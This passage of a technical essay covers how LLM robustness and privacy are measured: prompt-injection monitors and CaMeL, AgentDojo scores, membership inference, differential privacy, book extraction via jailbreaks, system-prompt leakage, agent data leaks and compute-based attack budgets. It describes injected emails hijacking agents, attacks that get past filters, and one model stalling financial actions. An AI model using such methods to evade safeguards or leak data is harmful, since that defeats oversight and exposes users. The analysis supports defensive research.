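A monitor outside the model can enforce limits even if the model obeys every instruction it reads. The simplest limit is to withdraw dangerous tools as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol gives a machine-checked proof that this prevents injected tool calls from leaking anything the reference agent would not, provided that every tool an injection could call is withdrawn permanently. The proof holds however the model interprets the text, but it assumes that each injection makes a single call and that secrets do not affect when the model obeys. If the sending tool remains available for even one step after the agent opens an email, an injected message can go out during that step.

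The drawback is that Maya's assistant could no longer reply to an email it had read. A monitor that blocked every action would also pass Dongol's test, so the usefulness floor matters here too. Asking Maya for approval would allow replies, but only if she approves the exact message. If she approves "the next email", an injected message can use up her approval, and the monitor will then block the reply she wanted to send.

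CaMeL, a design from 2025, keeps more tools available by separating the part of the system that decides what to do from the part that reads untrusted text. Suppose Maya asks the assistant to send the quarterly report to the address in Bob's latest email. A planning model receives her request but not the email, and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts an address and sends the report there. A second, quarantined model reads the email and can return only a value of the expected kind, here an address. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the programs use a restricted form of Python, and the system checks each tool call against a policy that depends on where the data came from.

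An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to this program, because the planner wrote the program before the system opened the email. But the instruction can still corrupt a value. If an adversary has forged Bob's message, the quarantined model may return the adversary's address, and the program will send the report there unless the policy blocks addresses from untrusted sources. A policy that always blocks them would make Maya's request impossible, since Bob's real address comes from an email too. The same problem appears in one of Dongol's 25 small test cases, where a system with CaMeL-style labels stops the leak but also blocks the honest reply. In another, the quarantined model's answer determines which of two actions the program takes, so an adversary who corrupts the answer can choose the action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python, such as variables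 whose type can change while the program runs, make it hard to guarantee how information flows.

Answers that go straight to the user are even less protected. If Maya asks only for a summary, an injected sentence can make the quarantined model write that her rent has doubled, and there is no tool call for the policy to check. The false documents in *DRNOISE* would get through in the same way, since they contain no instructions. Separation limits what an adversary can make the system do, but Maya may still act on a false summary.

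### Measuring usefulness and hijacking together

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark that measures both an agent's usefulness and its resistance to injection. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user task with a goal an attacker tries to inject. The tasks involve banking, travel bookings, Slack messages and office work such as email. Separate programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

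Suppose testers give Maya's assistant 20 tasks and pair each with five injected goals, which makes 100 security cases.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | User tasks solved with no attack | 18 of 20, or 90% |
| Utility under attack | Security cases in which the agent solves the user's task with no adversarial side effects | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| Targeted attack success rate | Security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal | 8 of 100, or 8% |

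In the remaining 22 cases, the assistant neither solved the task cleanly nor did what the attacker wanted. It may have stopped work or become confused. Maya is worse off in those cases too, but the targeted rate excludes them. When testers try several attacks on each case, *AgentDojo* counts the case as a success for the attacker if any attack works.

An agent can also have a low targeted attack success rate because it does very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default instructions, but often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers then told the model that it had enough information to act, so that they would not mistake inactivity for resistance.

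*AutoDojo* reports results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a model released in 2026, in AgentDojo's environments. With no defence, a fixed attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. With PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, the rate fell to 0.0%, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. *AutoDojo*'s own attacks then got past the filter in 8.2% of all cases and 13.2% of the banking cases. A company that tolerated hijacking in 5% of cases and required 80% benign utility would have to reject the filtered system on both counts, although the system would have had a perfect security score if tested only with the fixed attack. NIST also found that testing only with known attacks can make a model look safer than it is. An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when testers developed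 new attacks for it.

### Mistakes the adversary did not cause

Language models make mistakes even when no one is attacking them, so if every wrong answer under attack counts against robustness, no model is robust. In the example above, the assistant failed to solve the user's task cleanly in 30% of the security cases, a rate that *AgentDojo* sometimes reports as the "untargeted attack success rate". But it also failed 10% of its tasks without an attack, so the adversary cannot have caused all the failures in the security cases.

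For wrong answers, it seems reasonable to count only the errors an adversary adds. Mistakes the system makes without an attack already count against it through the usefulness floor, so including them in the failure measure would penalise it twice for them. The earlier argument for applying a tolerance to the whole failure rate, and not to the increase under attack, concerned forbidden outputs, which are just as dangerous when nobody attacks.

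Subtracting one accuracy from the other is a poor way to find the added errors, because a weak model has little accuracy to lose. In *DRNOISE*, Qwen3-32B lost only 7.3 percentage points, far fewer than any other model, but it had solved only 13% of the tasks to begin with. The false document changed its answer to the false one in 61.3% of those. *DRNOISE* calls this share conditional deference:

|C ∩ D| / |C|,

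where C is the set of tasks the model solves without the false document and D is the set for which it gives the planted answer when the document is present. A developer cannot improve this figure simply by making the model worse at everything.

A model's answers can change between two runs by chance, even without an adversary. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, it will miss about a tenth of the questions in the second run that it got right in the first. Testers can estimate this effect by comparing two runs without an attack. They can also count only changes to the planted answer, since a random mistake seldom matches it. This doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, where every wrong answer matches the planted one.

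For hijacked actions, testers should count every case in which the assistant carries out the attacker's goal, as *AgentDojo* does, even if the assistant would have failed the user's task without the attack. An adversary who gets the assistant to forward Maya's invoice to a stranger has succeeded, even if the assistant would have botched her summary anyway. Testers seldom need to correct this count for ordinary errors, because an assistant is very unlikely to send an invoice by accident to the one address the adversary chose. Other goals are easier to confuse with accidents. For example, an adversary might want the assistant to leave a particular complaint out of the summary, which assistants sometimes do by mistake. Testers then have to run the assistant on the same inbox many times, with and without the injected text, and compare how often it omits the complaint.

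## Privacy and what a model must not reveal

An adversary may want information rather than a wrong answer or an unauthorised payment. Suppose a hospital has trained a language model on its patients' letters and runs it as an assistant that can also look up current records. Attackers could want very different secrets from the assistant, and a safeguard for one may not protect the others.

| What the adversary seeks | Example at the hospital | NIST's classification | Traditional security term |
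|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Whether Anna's letter was in the training data, or what it contained | Privacy | Confidentiality of data |
| Data in the current context | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or another patient's notes | Privacy | Confidentiality of data |
| The model's parameters | A copy good enough to sell | Privacy | Confidentiality of the model |
| Facts inferred about a person | Anna's probable illness, deduced from her appointments | Privacy if the model learned from her data, otherwise not listed | None, if the adversary had a right to every fact used |

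*Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) follows NIST in counting the theft of parameters as an attack on privacy. The older term, confidentiality, is still worth distinguishing from privacy. A hospital can keep its letters confidential during training by encrypting them, but the finished model may reveal them in its answers.

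A natural way to measure failure to protect a model's parameters is by how closely a copy made within the adversary's budget behaves like the original. Adversaries often steal parameters to prepare stronger attacks, including attacks on the training data.

### The membership game

Membership inference, in which the adversary tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, has the most exact definition of these failures. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, state it as a game between an adversary and a referee:

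1. The referee draws n records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the referee picks one of the training records, and on tails, a fresh record from the population.
3. The adversary receives that record and access to the model, knows n and what the population looks like, and guesses how the coin fell.

The adversary's advantage is

Adv = 2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1,

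which is 0 for someone who guesses at random and 1 for someone who is always right. It also equals the share of training records the adversary correctly calls members minus the share of fresh records the adversary wrongly calls members. If those shares are 60% and 30%, the adversary is right 65% of the time and has an advantage of 0.3.

Models often reveal which records they were trained on because they overfit, meaning they do better on those records than on new ones. Yeom and colleagues showed that overfitting is enough to give an adversary an advantage in inferring membership in the training data. It isn't necessary, though, since a training program that someone has tampered with can produce a model that reveals membership while hardly overfitting.

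Random guessing is the wrong baseline for many other secrets. If 90% of a clinic's patients have diabetes, anyone can be right about 90% of them without using the model. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, therefore give a general form of the adversary's advantage, (p − g)/(1 − g), where p is the adversary's success rate with the model and g is the rate without it. An adversary who uses the model and is right about 92% of the clinic's patients has an advantage of 0.2.

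Because the referee picks the record at random, this advantage is an average over patients, and it can be small even when a few patients are badly exposed. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 1,000 patients, ten of whom have very unusual records, and an adversary can recognise those ten with certainty but learns nothing about anyone else. If the adversary says "member" only for those ten, the advantage is just 0.01, although their membership is fully exposed. Salem and colleagues describe a stricter game in which the adversary chooses the record, so that the result covers the most exposed patient. Testers can also report how many members an attack identifies while wrongly labelling almost no non-members as members.

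### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what an adversary can learn about any record, however unusual. Let M be the training procedure, including its random choices, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ.

Under differential privacy, no training result may be more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with another that differs in a single record, apart from a small allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far any one record can move the parameters at each training step and then adding random noise.

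After seeing the model, an adversary can use Bayes' rule to update the odds that Anna's record was in the data. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable this model is if her record was included than if it was not. *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* points out that when δ = 0, the definition caps this ratio at e^ε. An adversary who starts with even odds can therefore reach a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

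| ε | Largest likelihood ratio | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

At ε = 8 the guarantee rules out almost no inference about membership, although the model may leak very little. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the mathematical analysis is often pessimistic and that developers often choose large values of ε to keep their models accurate. The 2020 United States census used ε = 19.61, which, ignoring δ, would allow odds of more than 300 million to one. Testers can estimate the actual leakage by planting invented records in the training data and trying to detect them in the model's output, but this gives only a lower limit.

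The limit on the advantage also depends on the formula used. Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage cannot exceed e^ε − 1, but this limit is not useful once ε is above about 0.69, because it is then greater than 1, the largest possible advantage. The calculation from odds still gives a useful limit at ε = 1, where being right at most 73.1% of the time means an advantage of at most 0.46.

Vassilev and colleagues interpret δ as the probability of an accidental leak beyond what ε allows. δ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a program that publishes one patient's complete record, chosen at random from 1,000, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001.

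A large ε protects some secrets better than others. Suppose Anna's record contains a four-digit code, and an adversary who knows everything else in the data considers all 10,000 codes equally likely. Even at ε = 8, seeing the output can make the adversary at most 23% sure of the right code, because the initial chance of guessing it was so low. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) develops such limits for many goals besides inferring membership, using only the privacy parameters and the adversary's chance of success before seeing the output.

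These limits hold whatever else the adversary knows, as *On the ‘Semantics’ of Differential Privacy* (2008) showed for both versions of the definition. But they concern only the difference one record makes. If a model trained on hospital data shows that smokers have a high risk of some disease, an insurer who knows that Anna smokes may raise her premium. The insurer would have drawn the same conclusion without her record, so the inference does not violate differential privacy. The definition also does not protect the model's parameters from theft. Vassilev and colleagues cite several failed attempts to use it against property inference, in which an adversary learns something about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with HIV.

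### Memorised text

Language models can also repeat parts of their training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the standard test for this in *Extracting books from production language models*. A tester takes 100 tokens of text known to be in the training data, gives the model the first 50, and counts an extraction if the model reproduces the other 50 exactly.

A single attempt can miss a lot, because a model's responses vary. If the model produces the right continuation with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

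1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a single attempt will probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 attempts and 95% with 300. A definition that allows for this has to fix both the number of attempts and the probability of success that counts as a failure of the model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) samples 100 continuations for each excerpt of a book and reports the share of the book's words that appear in at least one extracted passage.

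Requiring an exact match also misses copies with trivial changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the exact passage had a measured probability of zero, while versions within an edit distance of five had a combined probability of 0.863. Allowing a few edits makes sense for novels but less so for medical letters, where changing "positive" to "negative" is a single edit and makes the leaked fact false.

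In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues measured how much of a book they could get each of four commercial models to reproduce in long, nearly exact passages. The models have since been superseded. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Needed, 258 attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | Not needed |
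| Grok 3 | 70.3% | Not needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Needed, 5,179 attempts |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. A famous novel is also an extreme case, because the web contains many copies and quotations of it and its text is not secret. The experiment shows that commercial safeguards did not reliably prevent long recitations, but it did not measure how often models reveal private letters that appear only once in the training data.

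The standard test also assumes that the adversary already has half the passage. That may be realistic for a hospital letter, which often begins with an address and a stock phrase, and Vassilev and colleagues report that extraction generally works better the more the adversary knows. Stock phrases can also produce false positives, because a model may complete one correctly without ever having seen the letter. A single run can show that the text appeared, but we can't tell whether it came from Anna's letter without knowing what the model would have written without training on it.

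### Secrets in the prompt

System prompts and retrieved documents are part of the model's input, so the model can leak them without having memorised them. Vassilev and colleagues note that users can sometimes, just by asking, obtain database rows word for word from a system meant only to summarise them. They also cite a study in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. An adversary other than the user can try to extract the same material through prompt injection.

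Strict non-interference is a sensible requirement for other people's data, since what one patient sees should not depend on what another patient typed. That requirement cannot work for a system prompt, which exists to change the answers. If a travel company's prompt tells its chatbot never to discuss a rival airline, customers will work that out after a few questions. The company can forbid something narrower, such as reproducing the prompt's wording, and filters can check responses for words from the prompt, though a translation would get past such a filter.

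It is safer to keep sensitive information out of the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to design systems assuming that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it. If the hospital's software checks a user's permissions before fetching a record, the model cannot reveal records the user has no right to see. That check doesn't determine what the assistant may tell others on the user's behalf.

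### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which holds that a disclosure is wrong when it breaks the norms under which the information was shared. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a flow of information by five things: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (the transmission principle), such as "in confidence" or "for treatment". The flow is proper only if all five fit the norms of the situation.

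Suppose the hospital's assistant writes, "Anna has been taking lithium since March." Sending this to the anaesthetist preparing for her operation is proper and may prevent a dangerous mistake, but sending it to her employer, who has asked when she will be back at work, is a breach of privacy. Checking the recipient isn't always enough, because the anaesthetist might also be Anna's neighbour and ask out of curiosity rather than for her care. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) tests models with similar pairs, such as a doctor who discusses a patient's depression with a consulting specialist or with friends at a dinner party.

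A judge who reads only the sentence about lithium cannot tell which case applies, so the context C in Judge(R, P, C), introduced earlier for restricted outputs, would have to include the recipient and the terms of the disclosure.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respect such norms in office work. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, using information from email and shared documents. The agent needs to read those documents, but one contains a background check that the manager should not receive. Across 936 tasks, the researchers listed 2,771 protected items and the people who must not see each one. They counted a task as a leak if any item reached someone who must not see it. They tested 12 combinations of a model and a framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. Six of these combinations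 show the range of results.

| Model and framework | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

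All 12 agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, so the leaks did not come from a general inability to do the work. Claude Opus 5's leakage rate differed by about 11 percentage points between frameworks, so a leakage rate describes the whole system, not the model alone. Agents leaked the least when information looks sensitive in any context. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of the US Social Security numbers, but 84.7% of the personal preferences.

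These rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce. The researchers reworded the instructions in ways that tend to cause leaks, such as asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. They also didn't give the agents the list of protected items or the privacy policies behind it.

It is harder to say whose norms the test measures. An item counted as protected only if it was one of a fixed list of sensitive types, a policy or law forbade disclosing it, and three "personas" with different attitudes to privacy all objected. But a language model played all three personas, and GPT-5.4 both generated the tasks and judged the leaks. Guo and colleagues report that human checks agreed closely with the results. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) had criticised earlier benchmarks for relying on automated checks instead of human judgments about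 disclosure, and that criticism still partly applies to this benchmark.

### What counts as one person's data

Differential privacy and the membership game both assume that the training data consists of separate records, each belonging to somebody. A hospital database fits that description, but the text used to train a language model usually doesn't.

Facts about one person may appear in many places. If eight letters mention Anna's diagnosis and the developer guarantees ε = 1 for each letter, the guarantee for all eight together is only ε = 8. An adversary who starts at even odds on whether the letters were in the data could then become up to 99.97% certain that they were, compared with up to 73% for a single letter. Removing exact duplicates before training would not help if the eight letters are worded differently.

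What counts as one record is often unclear. In a family's group chat, it could be a message, a conversation, or everything one person wrote. Salem and colleagues distinguish attacks on a record from attacks on a subject, who may have contributed many records. A model can have a mathematically correct privacy guarantee for single messages and still reveal that someone took part in the chat, because hundreds of that person's messages together show it.

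Guarantees for subjects are stronger, but they usually protect the author of a text rather than the people it describes. If Anna's sister writes about Anna's illness on a public forum, leaving out everything Anna wrote does not remove the post, and a guarantee for each author protects the sister. Anna gets a comparable guarantee only if the developer can find all the text about her, whoever wrote it. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how models handle information that concerns several people at once, known as interdependent information.

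Outside testers seldom know what a model was trained on, so they have no list of members and non-members for scoring guesses in the membership game. They could compare texts written before training ended with texts written afterwards, but an attack might then succeed by recognising when a text was written. Extraction tests are less affected, because a model is unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance. If extraction fails, however, the model may never have been trained on the text, it may have been trained on the text without retaining it, or the tester may have stopped too early.

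Contextual integrity avoids many of these difficulties because it distinguishes the person the information is about from whoever wrote or sent it. But it depends on norms, and people may not agree on any for new kinds of recipient. The disabled people interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) had detailed views on what a conversational assistant should do with what they told it, but much less detailed views about the company behind it. Agents can also learn the wrong norm from their surroundings. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to share sensitive details after seeing other agents do so.

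Tests of contextual integrity usually check whether a model reveals listed items, so they can miss what a recipient infers from what it does reveal. If the assistant tells Anna's employer only that she will be at the cancer clinic every Thursday, the employer may infer that she has cancer, even though the assistant never stated a diagnosis. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier benchmark for assessing each item separately, without considering what the recipient could infer. Glukhov and colleagues designed their leakage score for forbidden knowledge, but it could measure such inferences if testers knew what the employer already believed.

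### Inside robustness or beside it

The NIST definition of robustness includes privacy, and one reason to agree is that the attacks overlap. Ahmed and colleagues needed a jailbreak to make two of their four models recite a book, and the same injected sentence can make an agent send money or a medical record. The general definition also applies to privacy unchanged. A hospital could limit the membership advantage to 0.05 and the share of attempts that expose another patient's notes to one in 100,000, each within a stated budget. If the hospital left privacy out, it could truthfully call an assistant robust for refusing every dangerous request, even if the assistant gave any patient's history to anyone who asked cleverly.

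The main argument for keeping privacy separate is that models can disclose protected information when nobody is attacking them. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, agents sent out background checks even though the users were honest, the recipients did nothing, and no one had asked for the protected information. A model might also memorise a patient's letter and repeat it to a doctor who had asked an innocent question. Data protection law covers such disclosures whether or not there is an adversary, but an organisation that treats privacy as a branch of security may test only for attacks. "Privacy" is also the wrong word for the theft of a model's parameters, which harms a company rather than a person, at least at first.

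Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure, and no series of attacks on the finished model can establish it. Attacks cannot establish classical robustness either, so this is a weaker reason than it seems for separating privacy from measured resistance to jailbreaks.

It makes sense to apply the earlier distinction between attacks and accidents here. The definition of robustness should cover disclosures that an adversary can cause, with separate tolerances for training records, data in the context and parameters, while a separate privacy requirement should cover disclosures in honest use. Some evidence will be relevant to both. For example, a phrase such as "make the briefing self-contained" leads an agent to reveal too much to an honest user's colleague, and a colleague who wants the information could get the user to include that phrase in the request.

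## The adversary's access, effort and chance of success

An experiment in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* shows how much a robustness figure can depend on the adversary's access. The researchers put a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text in front of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and ran an automated attack on 50 forbidden requests. They identified refusals by searching for refusal phrases. The protected model refused all 50 requests when the attack developed its prompts on the unprotected model, but none when the attack could work against the model and filter together. A developer could therefore truthfully report the system's robustness to this attack as either 100% or 0%, depending on the access given to the attacker.

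### Levels of access

Access ranges from planting text that the model will read to controlling its parameters, also called its weights.

| Access | What the adversary can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planted content | Put text where the system will read it, often without seeing the response | A stranger who emails Maya's assistant |
| Chat | Send any input and read the response | An ordinary user |
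| Chat with scores | Also see the probabilities of possible tokens | A customer whose programming interface reports them |
| Reading the weights | Inspect every internal value and calculate how a change of input would affect the output | A tester inside the company |
| Changing the weights | Retrain the model and run it without its safeguards | Anyone who has downloaded or stolen a copy |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses the middle three levels, which all leave the model unmodified. The adversary's knowledge of the defence matters too. Security engineers usually assume that the adversary knows how a system works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence against prompt injection that relied partly on a hidden prompt. Their automated attack succeeded in 76% of cases without any information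 about the defence and in 95% with the published description and code.

An adversary who controls the model's weights can defeat most guarantees that depend on refusal. A commercial chatbot's filters and standing instructions are separate from the model, so someone who runs a copy on their own computer can leave them out. Safety training changes the weights themselves, but the adversary can change them again with further training. The provider also cannot count queries to that copy, watch for suspicious patterns or close the adversary's account to stop them.

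Guarantees about what the weights contain hold up better than refusals when an adversary can modify the weights. If a model never learned how to make a nerve agent, removing its refusals will not produce the method, although an adversary who has the missing material could train the model on it. Differential privacy also still holds, because its limit applies to the trained weights themselves.

### Limits on effort

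In the classical definition, ε restricts the adversary to a small set of inputs. A jailbreaker can type anything that fits in the prompt, so a useful definition has to limit how much effort the adversary can spend finding an input that works.

Queries are the easiest kind of effort to count, and a provider can limit them per account. But one query can take far more effort than another, and methods differ widely in how many they need. Nasr and colleagues note that a standard automated attack runs for 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens, while the people who attacked o1-preview averaged at most 23 attempts per success. An adversary who runs the 256,000 queries on their own copy of a model would use none of the provider's limit.

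Time is another possible limit, as in the 90-day image contest. Expertise is the hardest limit to specify. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and compared the results with an automated search on some of the same tasks. The search succeeded on 69% of those tasks, and the participants as a group succeeded on all of them. This result is a good reason to include people in a test, but it does not show what a typical participant could do alone. A requirement that covers "a security professional working for a week" has to be tested with such professionals.

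### Computation as a measure of effort

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, published in June, measure effort by the number of arithmetic operations an attack requires. Passing a text through a language model takes roughly

2 · N · L

operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. The researchers add up these costs for the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge. After each step of an attack, they record the share of requests for which it has succeeded and the average computation spent so far. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. Their main summary of the curve is the computation at which the attack has succeeded on half the requests.

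They tested ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters on 200 forbidden requests from HarmBench and repeated every test ten times. Each attack had at most ten steps. One attack used the model's weights to optimise its prompts, another used a second language model to rewrite them, and the third used fixed templates. These are the results for four of the models, in trillions of operations. The percentages are the share of requests for which the attack had succeeded after ten steps.

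| Model | Weight-based attack | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Never reached half (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The larger Qwen2.5 model takes 20 times as much effort to attack through its weights as the smaller one, but only 2.8 times as much to attack with templates. An adversary who can choose will use the templates, so the smaller ratio is the better guide to how much protection the extra size gives. Qwen3's additional safety training made attacks by rewriting and templates somewhat harder and the weight-based attack much easier. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used prompts in natural language, whereas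 the weight-based attack finds strings unlike any of them. Within the safety-trained model, the effort required also varied about fivefold between types of harm, so an overall figure can hide a type that is easy to elicit.

An adversary without access to a model's weights can develop prompts on an open model and try them on the closed one. In the study, prompts transferred this way succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate levelled off after the first few steps of the search, so running the same search for longer would have raised it only slightly.

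The absolute totals are doubtful. By the paper's own formula and reported text lengths, one call to the 8-billion-parameter judge should take about 30 trillion operations, more than several of the totals that are supposed to include it. The running times are easier to interpret. The weight-based attack took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. A twentyfold increase in computation is no deterrent when the attack still takes so little time. None of the attacks adapted to a defence, and an adversary who did adapt might need less computation.

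Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is unnecessary and that defenders should aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic adversaries have. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computation because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They accept security that rests on computational difficulty, as in cryptography, but not a defence that a cluster of processors could break in a day. The general definition fits both positions because it doesn't fix the adversary's budget. Whether making attacks difficult protects anyone depends on how often the adversary has to repeat the work. Someone who finds a reusable prompt can share it with others without repeating the search, so the effort needed for a first success may greatly overstate the effort needed for later ones.

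### Repeated attempts

An adversary who wants dangerous instructions only needs to get them once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula used earlier for memorised text.

| Chance of failure per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
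| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A model that resists 99.9% of attempts will probably fail against someone who tries 1,000 times. Keeping the chance of any failure under 1% over those 1,000 attempts requires a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt. The homework assistant, with its 50 messages per request and 1% tolerance, would need a rate of about 1 in 5,000 per message. Testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000.

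The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. When that assumption is wrong, the calculation can overstate or understate the adversary's chance. If the developer has removed the randomness from the model's responses, sending the same prompt 1,000 times amounts to one attempt. An average over many requests can also mislead. If one request in 1,000 always gets a harmful answer and the other 999 never do, the average failure rate is 0.1%, but repeating one of the 999 will never work. A provider can also limit the number of attempts by closing an account after a few suspicious messages.

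On the other hand, an adversary who learns from each refusal and changes the prompt may have a much better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and the formula will then give too low a total. Testers who know only the average success rate for single attempts should therefore not extrapolate it to 1,000 attempts. They have to run long series of attempts and count how many series succeed.

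The definition must also specify whose attempts count together. If 1,000 adversaries act separately and each has a 1% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed. A limit on each adversary's chance of success may be adequate for insults, where every extra success does a little more harm. For instructions that could be used to kill thousands of people, the limit should cover all adversaries combined.

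### Harmful reachability

When a model refuses, the tester sees one response out of the many it might have produced. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, published in October, try to measure the others as well. They define the harmful reachability of a prompt x as

H(x) = Σ p(y | x),

where the sum runs over every continuation y of a fixed length that a judge would call harmful. H(x) is therefore the probability that a response drawn at random from the model turns out to be harmful.

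The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length, so instead of listing them all, the researchers build a tree of likely ones. At each step they keep the most probable next token, and also the second most probable if the first has less than 99% of the probability. After eight steps the tree has at most 256 branches. A judge labels the text at the end of each branch, and the researchers add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They count everything outside the tree as unknown, so if the judge's labels are correct, the total may be below the true probability of a harmful continuation of that length, but not above it.

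For an adversary who can change the prompt, the measure is the maximum of H over all the prompts the adversary finds within q queries. This separates the adversary's search for a bad prompt from the model's behaviour once it receives one.

They applied the measure to four open models and the 100 forbidden requests of JailbreakBench, another public test set. When the software always chose the most probable next token, all four models had a failure rate of 0%.

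| Model | Reachability, plain requests | Requests with any harmful response, 18 templates | Highest reachability, 18 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

The models had the same record of perfect refusal, but their probabilities of producing a harmful response differed by a factor of about 100. In a product that samples its responses at random, a request with a reachability of 0.211 would produce a harmful response within ten tries 91% of the time. At 0.002, the chance would be 2%. The models' ranking also depends on the adversary. Mistral was by far the worst on plain requests, but both Qwen models were worse than Mistral when the templates were used.

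The 100% figures in the table are less informative than they look, because for this comparison the researchers drew 100 responses for each template, giving each request 1,800 chances to be counted as a success. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000 would report success on about 83% of requests even if every response were harmless.

Reachability has its own weaknesses. The first eight tokens of a response can show that a model has started to comply, but seldom that it would provide anything useful. The judge for the tree was a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B. Kapoor and colleagues checked the estimates on 30 of the requests by drawing 100 responses to each prompt and having a different model judge them. Prompts with higher reachability tended to produce more harmful responses, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 for the four models. The measure is therefore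 useful for deciding which prompts to investigate, but it cannot replace the failure rate. The method also needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which outside testers often cannot get from commercial systems. The study did not test any model larger than 8 billion parameters.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many developers test a defence with a fixed collection of known attacks. To examine how useful such tests are, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and reported the results in October 2025. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it to the defence, and ran it with plenty of computation. They also checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled an automated judge.

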